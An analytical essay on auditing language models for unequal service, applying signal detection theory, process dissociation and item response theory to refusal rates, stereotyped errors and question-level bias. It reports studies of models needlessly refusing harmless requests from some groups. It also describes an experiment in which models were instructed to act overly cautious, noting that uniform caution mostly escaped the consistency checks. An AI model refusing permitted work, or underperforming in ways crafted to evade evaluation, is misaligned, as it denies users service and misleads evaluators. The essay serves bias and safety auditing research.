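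Changing the temperature changed both measures. In the base version of Llama 3 8B (without post-training), c on one set of questions rose from −2.51 at the lowest temperature to −1.43 at the highest. Over the same range, the chance that a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one rose from 75% to 86%. The model had not become more knowledgeable, since its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. Changing the rewards in a shooting game doesn't change the picture being judged, but changing a language model's temperature can change the answer being judged as well as how the model judges it.

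A prompt telling the models to be cautious shifted the threshold, c, by at most 0.11, but it also lowered sensitivity, d′, by 0.11 to 0.25. An auditor who sees d′ fall for some users therefore cannot assume that the model knows less about their requests.

Cacioli also compared Llama's base version with its post-trained version, and the result depended on the temperature. At a temperature of 1, their sensitivities were close (1.45 and 1.39) but their criteria were not (−1.92 and −2.40). This suggests that post-training mainly changes the threshold, which would fit the idea that post-training creates dispositions. At a temperature of 0.1, however, the sensitivities were further apart (1.03 and 1.43).

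The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally within both sets. Cacioli found that it varied more for right answers than for wrong ones in all 42 conditions. Suppose the difference were similar for refusals, with the standard deviation for harmless requests 0.6 times that for harmful ones. A pure change of threshold that raised group A's needless refusals from 10% to 18.9% would then also lower d′ from 2.56 to 2.40, and part of a disposition would look like a loss of ability. Cacioli's result comes from factual questions, though, and the ratio for refusals could be different.

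Refusals seem to fit the theory better. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same harmful and harmless requests under different system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering, and it was lower with the refusing prompts in every model. At a d′ of 2.4, a model would refuse 82% of harmful requests and 6.7% of harmless ones with the refusing prompts, compared with 74% and 4.0% with the answering prompts. Differences in d′ between prompts were smaller and less consistent. More explicit instructions also made the models more likely to refuse without reliably improving d′.

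The result is less certain for the strongest models. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave ten open-weight models 850 requests under each prompt, but gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30. A person also labelled 105 responses from these three models, and the automated labels matched the person's labels on 69% of them. The study shows that changing the developer's instructions can change a model's threshold, but it did not test whether changing the user's identity does too.

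Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, provide further evidence that sensitivity and threshold can vary independently. They asked 44 open models whether some action was wise, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. Within a family of models, sensitivity generally rose with size, as expected of an ability. The threshold followed size less consistently, and two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had thresholds on opposite sides of zero. Adjusting a model's internal activity moved its threshold without significantly changing its sensitivity.

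Dong and colleagues also asked 16 models reversed questions, such as whether the action was a mistake, and found that four were reluctant mainly because they preferred the word "No". This preference is a performance factor, so an auditor who asks a model "Is this request harmful?" should also ask "Is this request harmless?" They also point out that c depends on which examples a test contains. Comparing c between the trader and the accountant is therefore fair only if both send the same requests, or equally borderline ones.

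### Who is asking, and who is the request about?

To compare two groups of users, an audit needs both H and F for each group, but many audits measure only one. For example, the rise in Claude's refusals to less educated foreign users was measured on ordinary exam questions, so a lower threshold or a lower sensitivity would explain it equally well. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured only false refusals, using prompts with different sociodemographic personas. It also counted any reply beginning with "no," as a refusal, so it could have counted ordinary answers to a question about whether a remark is offensive.

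Other audits vary the group that the request is about instead of the group the user belongs to. Refusing to write an insult about Mexicans protects them, whereas refusing to help a Mexican user denies that person a service. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, inserted 41 groups into 800 requests for harmful content. Models refused more often when the target was Mexican than when it was American, Canadian or French. The models may detect insults to Mexicans more reliably, or they may be more likely to refuse any request that mentions Mexicans. Harmless requests about the same groups would help to distinguish these explanations, because a general tendency to refuse should also produce needless refusals, but Khorramrouz and Levy used only harmful ones.

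Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models on both kinds of prompt, again varying the group discussed. They found a correlation of −0.03 between the models' rates of needless refusals and harmful replies, and concluded that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about its vulnerability to harmful prompts. Under signal detection theory, this could happen if the models differ in both threshold and sensitivity, because the two differences have opposite effects on the correlation and can cancel out. If models differed only in threshold, those that refused more harmless prompts would give fewer harmful replies, and the correlation would be negative. If they differed only in sensitivity, the worse models would do badly on both measures, and it would be positive.

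Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and gave harmful replies to 0.3% of toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of harmless prompts and gave harmful replies to 29.7% of toxic ones, so the two models seem to differ mostly in threshold. Airavata, an Indian model, did worse than Llama on both measures, at 40.7% and 11.7%, which suggests it is worse at telling harmless prompts from toxic ones. We can't calculate an exact d′, the standard measure of this sensitivity, because the study counts a safe reply to a toxic prompt as a success even when the model did not refuse.

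Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people, more than for any other group. A lower threshold for refusing prompts on this topic should also have reduced harmful replies, but their rate was 0.19% for prompts about Jewish people and 0.04% for prompts about Muslims. This looks more like difficulty telling cases apart than extra caution, although the rates of harmful replies are tiny and the prompts about each group were not identical.

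Al Hasan and Biswas also corrected for differences in the mix of toxic and harmless prompts between groups. If a model refused 90% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones for every group, its overall refusal rate would be 74% for a group whose prompts were 80% toxic and 50% for a group whose prompts were half toxic. The mix of prompts would account for the entire 24-point gap. In their data the correction was much smaller, at most 1.2 percentage points in Llama 3 8B and 2.2 in Teuken, a European model.

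### Refusals in African languages

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) is the audit closest to the trader's case. It has two harmless and two harmful requests about each local situation, written in ten African languages and in English. Native speakers judged which requests were safe. The languages include Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, but not Nigerian Pidgin. The table compares the audits by what they varied and which requests they used.

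| Audit | Whose group varies | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | The user's | Yes | No |
| *No for Some, Yes for Others* | The persona's | Yes | No |
| Khorramrouz and Levy | The target's | No | Yes |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | The target's | Yes | Yes |
| Azime and colleagues | The user's, through language | Yes | Yes |

Azime and colleagues first asked models to label each request as safe or unsafe. Some were guardrail models, separate programs that screen requests before or after a chatbot sees them. In African languages, Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while the other guardrail models tended to flag harmless ones. A company that put one of the stricter guardrails in front of a good chatbot could refuse Hausa speakers whom the chatbot would have helped. An auditor who tested only the finished product might then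 blame the chatbot for the guardrail's refusals.

They also had some models reply to the requests, and another model scored the replies out of 100. For handling safety and risk, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 in African languages and 98.8 in English, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 76.0. Llama's scores for language quality were 8.4 in African languages and 74.1 in English, so a competence gap very plausibly explains much of its lower safety score in African languages.

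Many of the weaker models' replies were unhelpful because they were garbled, incomplete or irrelevant. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance" and warn that it can make a model seem safer than it is. It can also look like a stricter threshold. Suppose a model treats every group as it treats group A, refusing 90% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests, but 10% of its Hausa replies are unusable whatever the request. If an auditor counts these as refusals, the measured refusal rates for Hausa become 91% and 19%, d′ falls to 2.22 and c to −0.23. Hausa speakers would appear to face the same rate of needless refusals as groups B and C, and part of the cause would look like a disposition. Auditors can avoid this mistake by counting unusable replies separately.

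Azime and colleagues varied the language, which, like a dialect, is both a cue and something the model has to understand. No audit in the table reports both rates for identical requests in one language with only the user's description changed. For the trader, such an audit would be a matched-user test with both harmful and harmless questions about medicines. A lower c when the prompt mentions the stall would be good evidence of a disposition, whether the mention lowers the threshold or makes every request look more dangerous. A lower d′ would be harder to interpret, because the mention might lead the model to read the request less carefully or might just distract it, so this test also needs the neutral line.

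The audit would need to be fairly large. With 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests per user and rates like those in the first table, the standard error of the difference between two users is about 0.13 for c and 0.23 for d′, so the invented differences of 0.40 and 0.80 would be easy to detect. With 15 of each kind, the standard errors would be more than three times as large.

Strong models may refuse no harmless requests at all, which creates another difficulty because z(0) is infinite. The usual correction, which adds half a refusal to the count and one to the number of requests, is used in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026). It gives a z of −2.14 for no refusals in 30 requests but −3.29 for none in 1,000, so the auditor should send the same number of requests for both users. Gondil also used requests at five levels of harm. Intermediate levels would add close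 decisions, where a mild disposition is easiest to see.

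## Can stereotype and control be scored separately?

Signal detection theory describes the effect of a line about a market stall as a shift in the threshold or in the evidence. Process dissociation, which the psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced in 1991, instead estimates how often people answer from the facts in front of them and, when they don't, how often they follow a stereotype. Keith Payne applied it in 2001 to the weapon identification task, which is closely related to the shooting game. If a model makes more stereotyped mistakes in Pidgin than in English, separate scores might show whether it relies more on the stereotype in Pidgin or just answers from the facts less often.

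### A face, then a gun or a tool

In Payne's task, a Black or White face appears briefly on a screen, followed by a handgun or a hand tool. Participants have to ignore the face and press a key for "gun" or "tool". After a Black face, they identify guns faster when they have plenty of time, and mistake tools for guns more often when they have to hurry. *The Influence of Race on Weapon Identification* (Laukenmann, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies that found an average effect of 0.46 standard deviations, which is small to medium. In Ohio State News' *Whites more likely to misidentify tools as guns*, Payne compares the mistake to being tongue-tied, because participants saw the object clearly and still gave the wrong answer.

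When a gun follows a Black face, the stereotype fits, and there are two ways to get the answer right. Participants may respond to the object itself, with probability C (for control). If control fails, they may still press "gun" because of the face, with probability A (for automatic). So

P(correct when the stereotype fits) = C + (1 − C) × A

When a tool follows a Black face, "gun" is an error, and it happens only if control fails and the automatic response is "gun":

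P(stereotyped error when it does not fit) = (1 − C) × A

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves C, and dividing the second by 1 − C leaves A:

C = P(correct when the stereotype fits) − P(stereotyped error when it does not fit)

A = P(stereotyped error when it does not fit) / (1 − C)

A is therefore the chance of answering "gun" when control fails, and 0.5 means no preference for either answer. The same formulas give C and A for White faces, again with "gun" as the response, and the difference between the two A values measures racial bias. In Payne's 2001 experiment, race affected A but not C. A response deadline lowered C and left A unchanged.

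Payne, Lambert and Jacoby (2002), in *Best laid plans*, got the same result when each participant worked at three speeds. The 97 participants, none of them Black, completed 384 trials each. Their average error rates give these estimates:

| Deadline | C, Black faces | C, White faces | A, Black faces | A, White faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 milliseconds | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 450 milliseconds | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
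| 200 milliseconds | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Control (C) fell by about a third, while A hardly moved. Stereotyped errors became much more common. On this analysis, race influenced hurried people about as much as before, but they had less control to keep it out of their answers. The deadlines always went from longest to shortest, so tiredness may also have lowered C, but the 2001 experiment gave different people different deadlines and found the same pattern.

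Payne and colleagues also told some participants to avoid using race and others to act as racial profilers. Errors that fitted the stereotype exceeded errors that went against it by 1.5 percentage points when the instructions did not mention race, 2.7 points when they said to avoid it and 4.5 points when they said to use it. The 2.7-point gap was not reliably different from either of the others. But the two groups whose instructions mentioned race, taken together, showed more bias than the group whose instructions did not. Telling a chatbot to ignore a user's background could backfire in the same way.

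### Three times the errors, the same stereotype

Suppose an auditor gives a model short stories about a trader and an accountant, one of whom has misread the label on a medicine. The model has to name that person. In half of the stories the facts point to the trader, which fits a stereotype of traders as uneducated, and in the other half they point to the accountant. The auditor uses the same stories in English and in Pidgin, with these invented results:

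| Language | Correct when the stereotype fits | Stereotyped error when it does not | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Pidgin | 85% | 30% | 0.55 | 0.67 |

For English, C is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 and A is 0.10 / 0.15 = 0.67. For Pidgin, C is 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55 and A is 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67. The model wrongly blames the trader three times as often in Pidgin, yet A, the stereotype estimate, is the same. In both languages, the model blames him two-thirds of the time when it fails to work out the facts, but it fails more often in Pidgin.

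This conclusion depends on the stories that fit the stereotype. Accuracy on them fell from 95% to 85%, whereas a stronger stereotype should have raised it, because blaming the trader is correct in those stories. An auditor who used only the other stories would have seen errors triple and might have recommended changes to post-training, when improving the model's Pidgin would have removed more of the errors. But improving its Pidgin would leave A at 0.67, and the stereotype would reappear whenever a story was hard to follow.

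A low C does not by itself establish a competence gap, because the deadline lowered C even in people who could tell a gun from a tool. Payne, in *Conceptualizing Control in Social Cognition*, points out that one could calculate a similar estimate for an eye examination or for calling bluffs at poker, and that its meaning depends on the task. In the weapon task, C was related both to people's general control of attention and to their motivation to avoid prejudice, so it mixes ability with effort. In a model, C could fall because the Pidgin is too difficult or because the model reasons too little before it answers.

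Laukenmann notes that A can include a plain guessing tendency, so it is not a pure measure of a disposition either. If the trader always comes first in the story and the model tends to pick the first name when unsure, A will be high even without any stereotype. Reversing the order in half of the stories would deal with this.

### Which process wins?

Process dissociation belongs to a family of methods called multinomial processing trees. Each branch of a tree is a sequence of mental steps that succeed or fail. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of following it, and adding the results for all branches that end in the same response gives the chance of that response. In Payne's tree, control determines the response whenever it succeeds. The Stroop model comes from a task where people name the ink colour of a word, such as "red" printed in blue. In this model, the automatic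 process determines the response whenever it occurs, and control matters only when it doesn't. The Quad model has separate parameters for identifying the object, activating the stereotype, overcoming it and guessing.

Laukenmann compared seven trees on the weapon task, the shooting game and the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which measures how much harder people find it to sort items when the categories are paired against a stereotype. Process dissociation did best on all three, and none of the trees in which the automatic response overrides control fitted the data acceptably. This is good evidence for Payne's tree in people. Nobody has run the comparison on language models, though, and the choice of tree could reverse the result of the invented audit.

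Suppose the stereotype decides the answer with probability S. Otherwise the model works out the facts with probability K, and if that fails, it guesses evenly. The two percentages for each language then add up to 1 + S, so the influence of the stereotype, S, is three times as large in Pidgin (0.15) as in English (0.05).

Payne's equations also assume that C is the same whether or not the stereotype fits, which psychologists call the invariance assumption. If the model guesses evenly when unsure but follows the facts better when they match the stereotype, the same percentages give yet another result.

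| Assumption | English | Pidgin | Influence of the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control wins and is equal for all stories | C = 0.85, A = 0.67 | C = 0.55, A = 0.67 | Unchanged |
| The stereotype wins | S = 0.05, K = 0.89 | S = 0.15, K = 0.65 | Triples |
| Control wins but depends on the story; guesses are even | C = 0.90 if the stereotype fits, 0.80 if not | C = 0.70 if the stereotype fits, 0.40 if not | Gap in C triples |

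All three sets of assumptions reproduce the percentages exactly, because for each language they have two unknowns to fit to two percentages. More stories of the same kind would make the percentages more precise but would not help to choose between the three sets.

The invariance assumption has often failed when tested. Klauer, Dittrich and colleagues (2015) tested it in the Stroop task, a memory task and the weapon task in *The invariance assumption in process-dissociation models*. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer report in *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments* that these tests revealed strong violations in several cases. In their own experiment with 486 people, they also found violations in a related model of moral judgment.

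Testing the assumption takes more data than the standard weapon task provides. The task gives four error rates, one for each pairing of face and object, which is just enough to estimate a C and an A for each race. If C could differ in all four pairings, there would be six unknowns. Laukenmann therefore used one block of trials in which 70% of the objects were guns and another in which 30% were. If the mix affects only A, the leaning towards "gun", there are eight error rates for eight unknowns, four values of C and four of A.

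In the first of these studies, C was higher for guns than for tools (about 0.31 and 0.21), and the gap was much the same after Black and White faces. A violation like this distorts the results little. Laukenmann calculates that if the true values of A were 0.60 after Black faces and 0.50 after White ones, the usual equations would give 0.63 and 0.53, leaving the difference almost unchanged. The distortion was potentially worse among participants told to use racial profiling. Their C was 0.40 for guns and 0.24 for tools after Black faces, but 0.28 and 0.31 after White faces. Race affected how well they identified the object, which the usual equations do not allow for. Klauer and colleagues had found a similar effect without any such instruction, perhaps because some of their participants had started profiling on their own.

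### The nearest study of language models

No published study appears to have estimated C and A for a language model. Cohen and Kincaid (2026) came closest in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, which adapts the IAT. Associative interference means that a model sorts words less accurately when the categories are paired against a stereotype. On each trial, the model was given a word and had to choose between two pairings, such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family". The genders were swapped in half of the trials. In this example, the correct choice depended only on whether the word belonged with career or family.

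Claude Sonnet 4 was 8.6 percentage points less accurate when the career and family pairings were swapped (95% interval 2.6 to 17.3). The drop was 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for GPT-5, whose interval included zero. For science and arts, the drops were 2.0, 0.2 and 0.1 points, in the same order. Each condition had only 80 trials, so Claude's largest drop means it got about seven more words wrong.

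Cohen and Kincaid conclude that modern systems can substantially reduce such interference. In Payne's terms, however, the drop in accuracy is

drop = (1 − C) × (2A − 1)

so it can be small because A is near 0.5 or because C is near 1. The drops in the invented audit are 5 points in English and 15 in Pidgin, although A is the same. GPT-5 may have weaker associations between gender and careers than Claude, or it may have equally strong ones and sort the words almost perfectly. The second possibility matters for the trader, because the associations could affect his answers as soon as a task became hard enough.

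Harder questions would help to settle this because they would produce more failures of control, and A can be estimated only from those failures. With 80 stories of each kind per language, the standard error of the difference in A between English and Pidgin would be about 0.15, so finding similar values would be very weak evidence that A is the same in both. With 1,000 of each kind, the standard error would fall to about 0.04. But if C were 0.98, a single estimate of A would have a standard error of about 0.1 even with 1,000 of each.

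Estimates of bias also depend on the task. Laukenmann and Calanchini (2025) gave 372 people the weapon task, the shooting game and the IAT, with the same time limit and pictures. Estimates of C and A correlated highly across the tasks, but estimates of racial bias correlated only moderately. In Laukenmann's account, the bias estimates correlated at 0.38 between the weapon task and the shooting game, and at no more than 0.16 between either of them and the IAT. If IAT scores poorly predict people's mistakes in telling guns from tools, they probably don't reliably predict how a model treats its users.

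### What would a model audit need?

An audit needs questions whose context supports the stereotype as well as questions whose context contradicts it. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses questions whose context gives explicit evidence against the stereotyped answer, in several languages. An auditor could use these for half of the test, but would have to match them with equally difficult questions whose context supports the stereotype.

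The model also has to choose one of the answers. Suppose it refuses 20% of the English stories and the auditor counts each refusal as neither correct nor a stereotyped error. The rates become 76% and 8%, C falls to 0.68 and A to 0.25. A model that leans towards the stereotype would then appear to lean against it. Cohen and Kincaid avoid this by analysing refusals and malformed replies separately, and over 98% of the replies in their study were valid. If a model refuses much more often than in their study, leaving refusals out could also mislead, because the model may refuse mainly when it is unsure, and those cases carry information about A.

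Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer let people skip dilemmas, and the skips gave them enough extra data to test the invariance assumption. Their model assumes that people skip only when neither process has produced an answer. This assumption seems doubtful for a chatbot, which may have learned to refuse any question that mentions ethnicity, even when the facts are clear.

The hardest requirement to meet is a good reason to think that control wins over the stereotype. *Cognitive processes underlying the weapon identification task* (Laukenmann, Erdfelder and colleagues, 2023) compared four accounts of how people respond, using response times as well as errors. In the best account, the stereotype produces a first response that control may then override, so control can win even though it comes later. Response times provide no such evidence for a language model that answers in a single token, because a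 typical model goes through the same number of steps whether or not the facts conflict with a stereotype.

Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, looked for signs of the two processes in another way. They had 15 models classify words as living or nonliving, and repeated each word after a varying number of others. In models without post-training, repetition made the right answer much more probable, however many words came in between. In most post-trained models the benefit was weaker and faded with distance, and in two it became a disadvantage. Ren and Wang call the first pattern automatic and the second controlled. The experiment suggests that post-training changes how models use earlier text, but it did not involve stereotypes and gives no reason to prefer one tree over another.

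Limiting reasoning would be a more direct test because it resembles Payne's deadline. If Payne's tree is right and the limit affects only control, C should fall and A should stay at 0.67. If the stereotype overrides control instead, lowering K from 0.89 to 0.50 with S fixed at 0.05 would reduce the estimated A to 0.55. The auditor could run this test in English alone, before comparing languages.

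The stories about labels measure what a model concludes about traders, not how it serves them. To test service, the auditor could run a matched-user test with medical questions in English and make the model choose between explaining and referring the user to a doctor. Pharmacists would decide beforehand which choice is right for each question. If the model has learned to dismiss traders, referral fits that tendency, and it is the right choice for a question about crushing chest pain but the wrong one for the question about ibuprofen. If A, scored for the choice to refer, were higher for the trader, that would point to a disposition. A model that chooses "explain" in the test might still write the trader only two lines in an ordinary conversation, so the auditor would also have to compare its choices with the answers it gives freely.

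## Does the gap remain after matching on ability?

Exam boards have long faced a version of the auditor's problem. When one group of pupils scores lower on a test, those pupils may know less about the subject, perhaps because they went to worse schools, or some of the questions may be unfair to them. Testers can't tell which from average scores, so they compare how pupils of equal ability from the two groups do on each question.

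Suppose strong pupils get a question right 90% of the time and weak pupils 40%, whichever group they belong to. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B are strong, A will get it right 80% of the time and B 50%. That 30-point gap disappears when we compare strong pupils with strong and weak with weak, so it reflects ability. If strong pupils in group B got it right only 70% of the time, the question would show differential item functioning (DIF), meaning it is harder for one group than for another of equal measured ability.

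Testers usually measure ability with item response theory, which explains each answer by the ability of the person and the difficulty of the question. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

This is the test-theory formula that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues started from, with a set to 1. Again, θ is ability and b is difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a right answer is 50%. If the question is 1.14 units harder for one group, someone in that group with the same ability has a chance of 1 / (1 + exp(1.14)), or about 24%. The same increase in difficulty lowers a 90% chance to 74%.

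A shift of 1.14 is large by the standards of school tests. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) gives the usual scale as −2.35 × ln(α), where α is the ratio of the two groups' odds of a right answer at equal ability. Values above 1.5 or below −1.5 count as large. In the Rasch model, ln(α) is the difference in difficulty between the groups, so a difference counts as large beyond about 0.64 units. Of about 42,000 questions written for American state tests, only about 1.2% differed that much between girls and boys.

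### Anchor questions

The Rasch model's predictions depend only on θ − b, so shifting every ability and every difficulty by the same amount leaves them unchanged. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) shows this for a slightly more general model. If a group does worse on everything, we cannot tell from the answers alone whether the group is weaker or the whole test is harder for it.

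Testers deal with this by using anchor questions, which they assume are equally hard for both groups. They treat any difference on the anchors as a difference in ability and judge the other questions against it. Suppose many models take a medical test in English and in Pidgin. The anchors appear 0.9 units harder in Pidgin, and the question about ibuprofen appears 2.04 units harder. Testers would attribute 0.9 of those 2.04 units to lower ability in Pidgin and count the remaining 1.14 as DIF.

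The models take the place of the pupils here, and each model is in both groups because it takes the test in both languages. The result depends on the anchors being equally hard in both languages, which the answers alone cannot prove.

### One test in eleven languages

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ran this kind of analysis on two translated tests. MGSM has 250 primary-school maths problems in 11 languages, and the version of Global MMLU they used has 400 exam questions in seven. They gave MGSM to 102 models and Global MMLU to 103, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language.

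The anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. On MGSM this gave 63 anchors and left 187 questions to test. Each language was then compared with English, with the difference on the anchors subtracted.

On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM questions and 31.8% of the tested MMLU questions showed significant DIF relative to English. These are shares of the questions left after removing the most stable quarter. As a share of all 250 MGSM questions, 48.3% becomes about 36%. The average shift was 1.14 units on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU, but this ignores direction, so some of the questions became easier relative to the anchors. The languages also differed a great deal on MMLU:

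| Language | Tested questions with DIF | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0% | 1.05 |
| French | 22.4% | 1.12 |
| German | 25.3% | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26.1% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 26.6% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69.1% | 2.67 |

Without Swahili, the MMLU average would be 24%. A shift of 2.67 units would turn a 50% chance of a correct answer into 6% if the question became harder, or 94% if it became easier.

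Chance accounts for some of these shifts. With 100 independent models, the standard error of a difference in difficulty is roughly 0.3 units, so questions with no DIF would still show an average shift of about 0.25, which is far below 1.14. The significance tests are less reliable because they treat the models as independent, and many open models are modified copies of a few originals. If the 102 models carried only as much information as 40 independent ones, the standard errors would be 1.6 times as large and fewer questions would show significant DIF.

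Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability belongs to specific questions and is not a language-wide effect. The evidence for instability in specific questions is good, but the method cannot rule out a language-wide effect, because subtracting the anchors removes any such effect before the test begins. Ranks cannot reveal one either. If every question became 2 units harder in Swahili, the ranks would not change, and the same questions would serve as anchors.

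### What does a flagged question reveal?

A question can show DIF because it is poorly translated. If a maths problem has "three times as many" in English but something closer to "three more" in Swahili, the models are answering a different problem in Swahili. A question can also show DIF because it depends on cultural knowledge, such as how many innings a baseball game has, or because the models' knowledge is uneven. If the Swahili text they trained on covers football well and contract law badly, the law questions will be harder in Swahili than the models' overall level suggests.

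None of these is a learned disposition. A bad translation is a fault in the test and isn't evidence about the models. Missing cultural knowledge and uneven knowledge are competence gaps, although a model may know a fact in one language but fail to give it in another. A disposition could also cause DIF, for example if models gave Pidgin speakers vague answers about medicines but full answers about tax. That seems unlikely on MGSM, because there is little reason to expect a tendency to serve Swahili speakers badly to affect one arithmetic problem much more than another.

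The results by subject do not fit a simple cultural explanation either. On MMLU, 45.1% of the tested questions in science, technology and mathematics showed DIF, compared with 23.5% in the humanities, where cultural content should matter most. Dhar and colleagues, by contrast, found that the order of question difficulty was more consistent across languages in the sciences than in the humanities. Part of the reason may be that real shifts in difficulty are easier to miss in the humanities. Answers there were more predictable, and a question that nearly every model gets right gives little information about how hard it is.

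Explaining why a question was flagged can be hard even in school testing, where there is far more data. Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of questions and looked for the words that drove the predictions. Words such as "narrator", "summarize" and "feelings" went with questions that favoured girls, and "growth", "decay" and "nearest" with questions that favoured boys. Maeda and Lu's explanation is that the words indicate which part of the subject a question tests. If girls write better than boys with the same overall score, writing questions will show DIF even though they are meant to test writing. A few results look more like bias. For example, names such as "John" and "Karen" tended to go with questions that favoured White pupils, although the method finds correlations and cannot show that changing a name would help.

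In a model audit, "equal ability" means an equal overall score, and models can have the same overall score even when their strengths differ. For example, an audit using a medical test in Pidgin might flag every question about drug interactions simply because the models know less about interactions in Pidgin than about other parts of medicine.

Researchers cannot always explain why a question is flagged. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for DIF between families of models, such as Llama and Qwen, with 1,823 to 5,000 models for each of five tests. They split the models into two halves with no owners in common, and the same questions tended to favour the same families in both, so the pattern was real. Two language models then labelled the content of 250 flagged questions and 250 similar unflagged ones without knowing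 which were which. No broad type of content reliably distinguished the two groups.

### Matching on the tendency to refuse

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to refusals, where the "ability" is itself a tendency. A model passes an item when it safely handles a harmful request. Stewart and colleagues took the results of 81 models on 398 requests from the HarmBench test, sorted the models into three bands by overall score, and compared developers within each band. To allow for the number of comparisons, they simulated 5,000 sets of results without any DIF and flagged only differences larger than the largest one in almost every simulated set.

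OpenAI's and Anthropic's models differed on 13 requests. HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Results on the last kind depend heavily on what a model has memorised. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models on a separate score for each kind, only one request was still flagged. This fits the school-test result, since matching on one overall score had made ordinary differences in profile look like DIF.

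The drop from 13 to one exaggerates the change, though. Under a looser cutoff, the count fell from 94 to 50. Chance alone should flag about 20 of the 398 requests at that cutoff, so some differences between the developers probably survived the finer matching. Stewart and colleagues also warn that the separate scores come from the same requests being tested, so matching on them can remove real differences between developers. With only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, the audit could easily miss moderate differences.

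Their other comparison is more instructive for an audit of unequal service. Models available only through a company's own service passed 77.6% of the requests, and models that anyone can download passed 50.7%. Yet after matching, the strict cutoff flagged no requests, because the overall score included the large difference in the tendency to refuse and the method compares only models with similar scores.

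### When every answer gets worse

The same would happen to a disposition that made all of the trader's answers worse. In the invented figures below, models answer three questions in English, with a line about either an office in Leeds or a stall in Warri.

| Question | Accountant | Trader, every answer 1 unit worse | Trader, only medicines 1 unit worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 90% | 77% | 90% |
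| Tax | 70% | 46% | 70% |
| Medicines | 50% | 27% | 27% |
| DIF, with arithmetic and tax as anchors | – | None | 1 unit, on medicines |

In the middle column, the trader loses 13 to 24 points on every question, but the analysis shows no DIF. Instead, it estimates the models' ability as 1 unit lower when they answer him. That can't be right, because the models and questions are the same and only the line about the user has changed. The formula has no separate term for a disposition, so anything that lowers the scores on all the questions together is counted as lower ability.

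A disposition that affects most of the questions can lead an auditor to flag the wrong question. If it lowered the answers on tax and medicines, and the auditor used those two questions as anchors, the arithmetic question would appear to be 1 unit easier for the trader. The auditor might then investigate the arithmetic question, even though it was the only one the models had answered normally.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows, in an experiment with real models, how much a uniform change can hide. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every request, only on one category of harm, or only when a certain phrase appeared. They then checked whether each model's pattern of answers was improbable for its ability, as a pupil's would be if the pupil failed the easy questions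 and passed the hard ones. This check differs from a DIF analysis, but both judge answers against an ability estimated from those same answers.

The check caught 90% of the runs in which models were cautious about one category, and 97% of those in which a phrase triggered the caution. It caught only 35% of the runs in which models were cautious on every request, and only about 20% of them under two of the three wordings of the instruction. For comparison, it was set to flag 10% of ordinary models. Comparing each model with an estimate of its ability from before the instruction caught 84% of the runs with caution on every request.

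That comparison suggests that an auditor should estimate a model's ability from prompts without the cue and keep that estimate fixed when scoring the answers to the trader. In the middle column, the missing unit would then show up as a loss on every question. For a matched-user test in English, this means using the raw gap before any matching. Matching on the trader's own scores would be a mistake because it could remove the effect the auditor is looking for.

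Matching on ability works less well between languages. A model's ability in English is a poor guide to what it could do in Pidgin, so if its answers are uniformly worse in Pidgin, the cause could be a weak grasp of the language or a habit of giving Pidgin speakers worse answers. To tell which, the auditor would need other evidence, such as results from the translation controls for a dialect audit.

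### When to use it, and with how many models

DIF analysis is most useful when an auditor already expects an overall gap and wants to know where it is unusually large. For a medical test in English and Pidgin, it could pick out 20 questions from 200 for Pidgin speakers and pharmacists to check. If a flagged question is well worded and the models can translate it, a matched-user test on that question is a sensible next step. Finding no DIF is not evidence of equal treatment.

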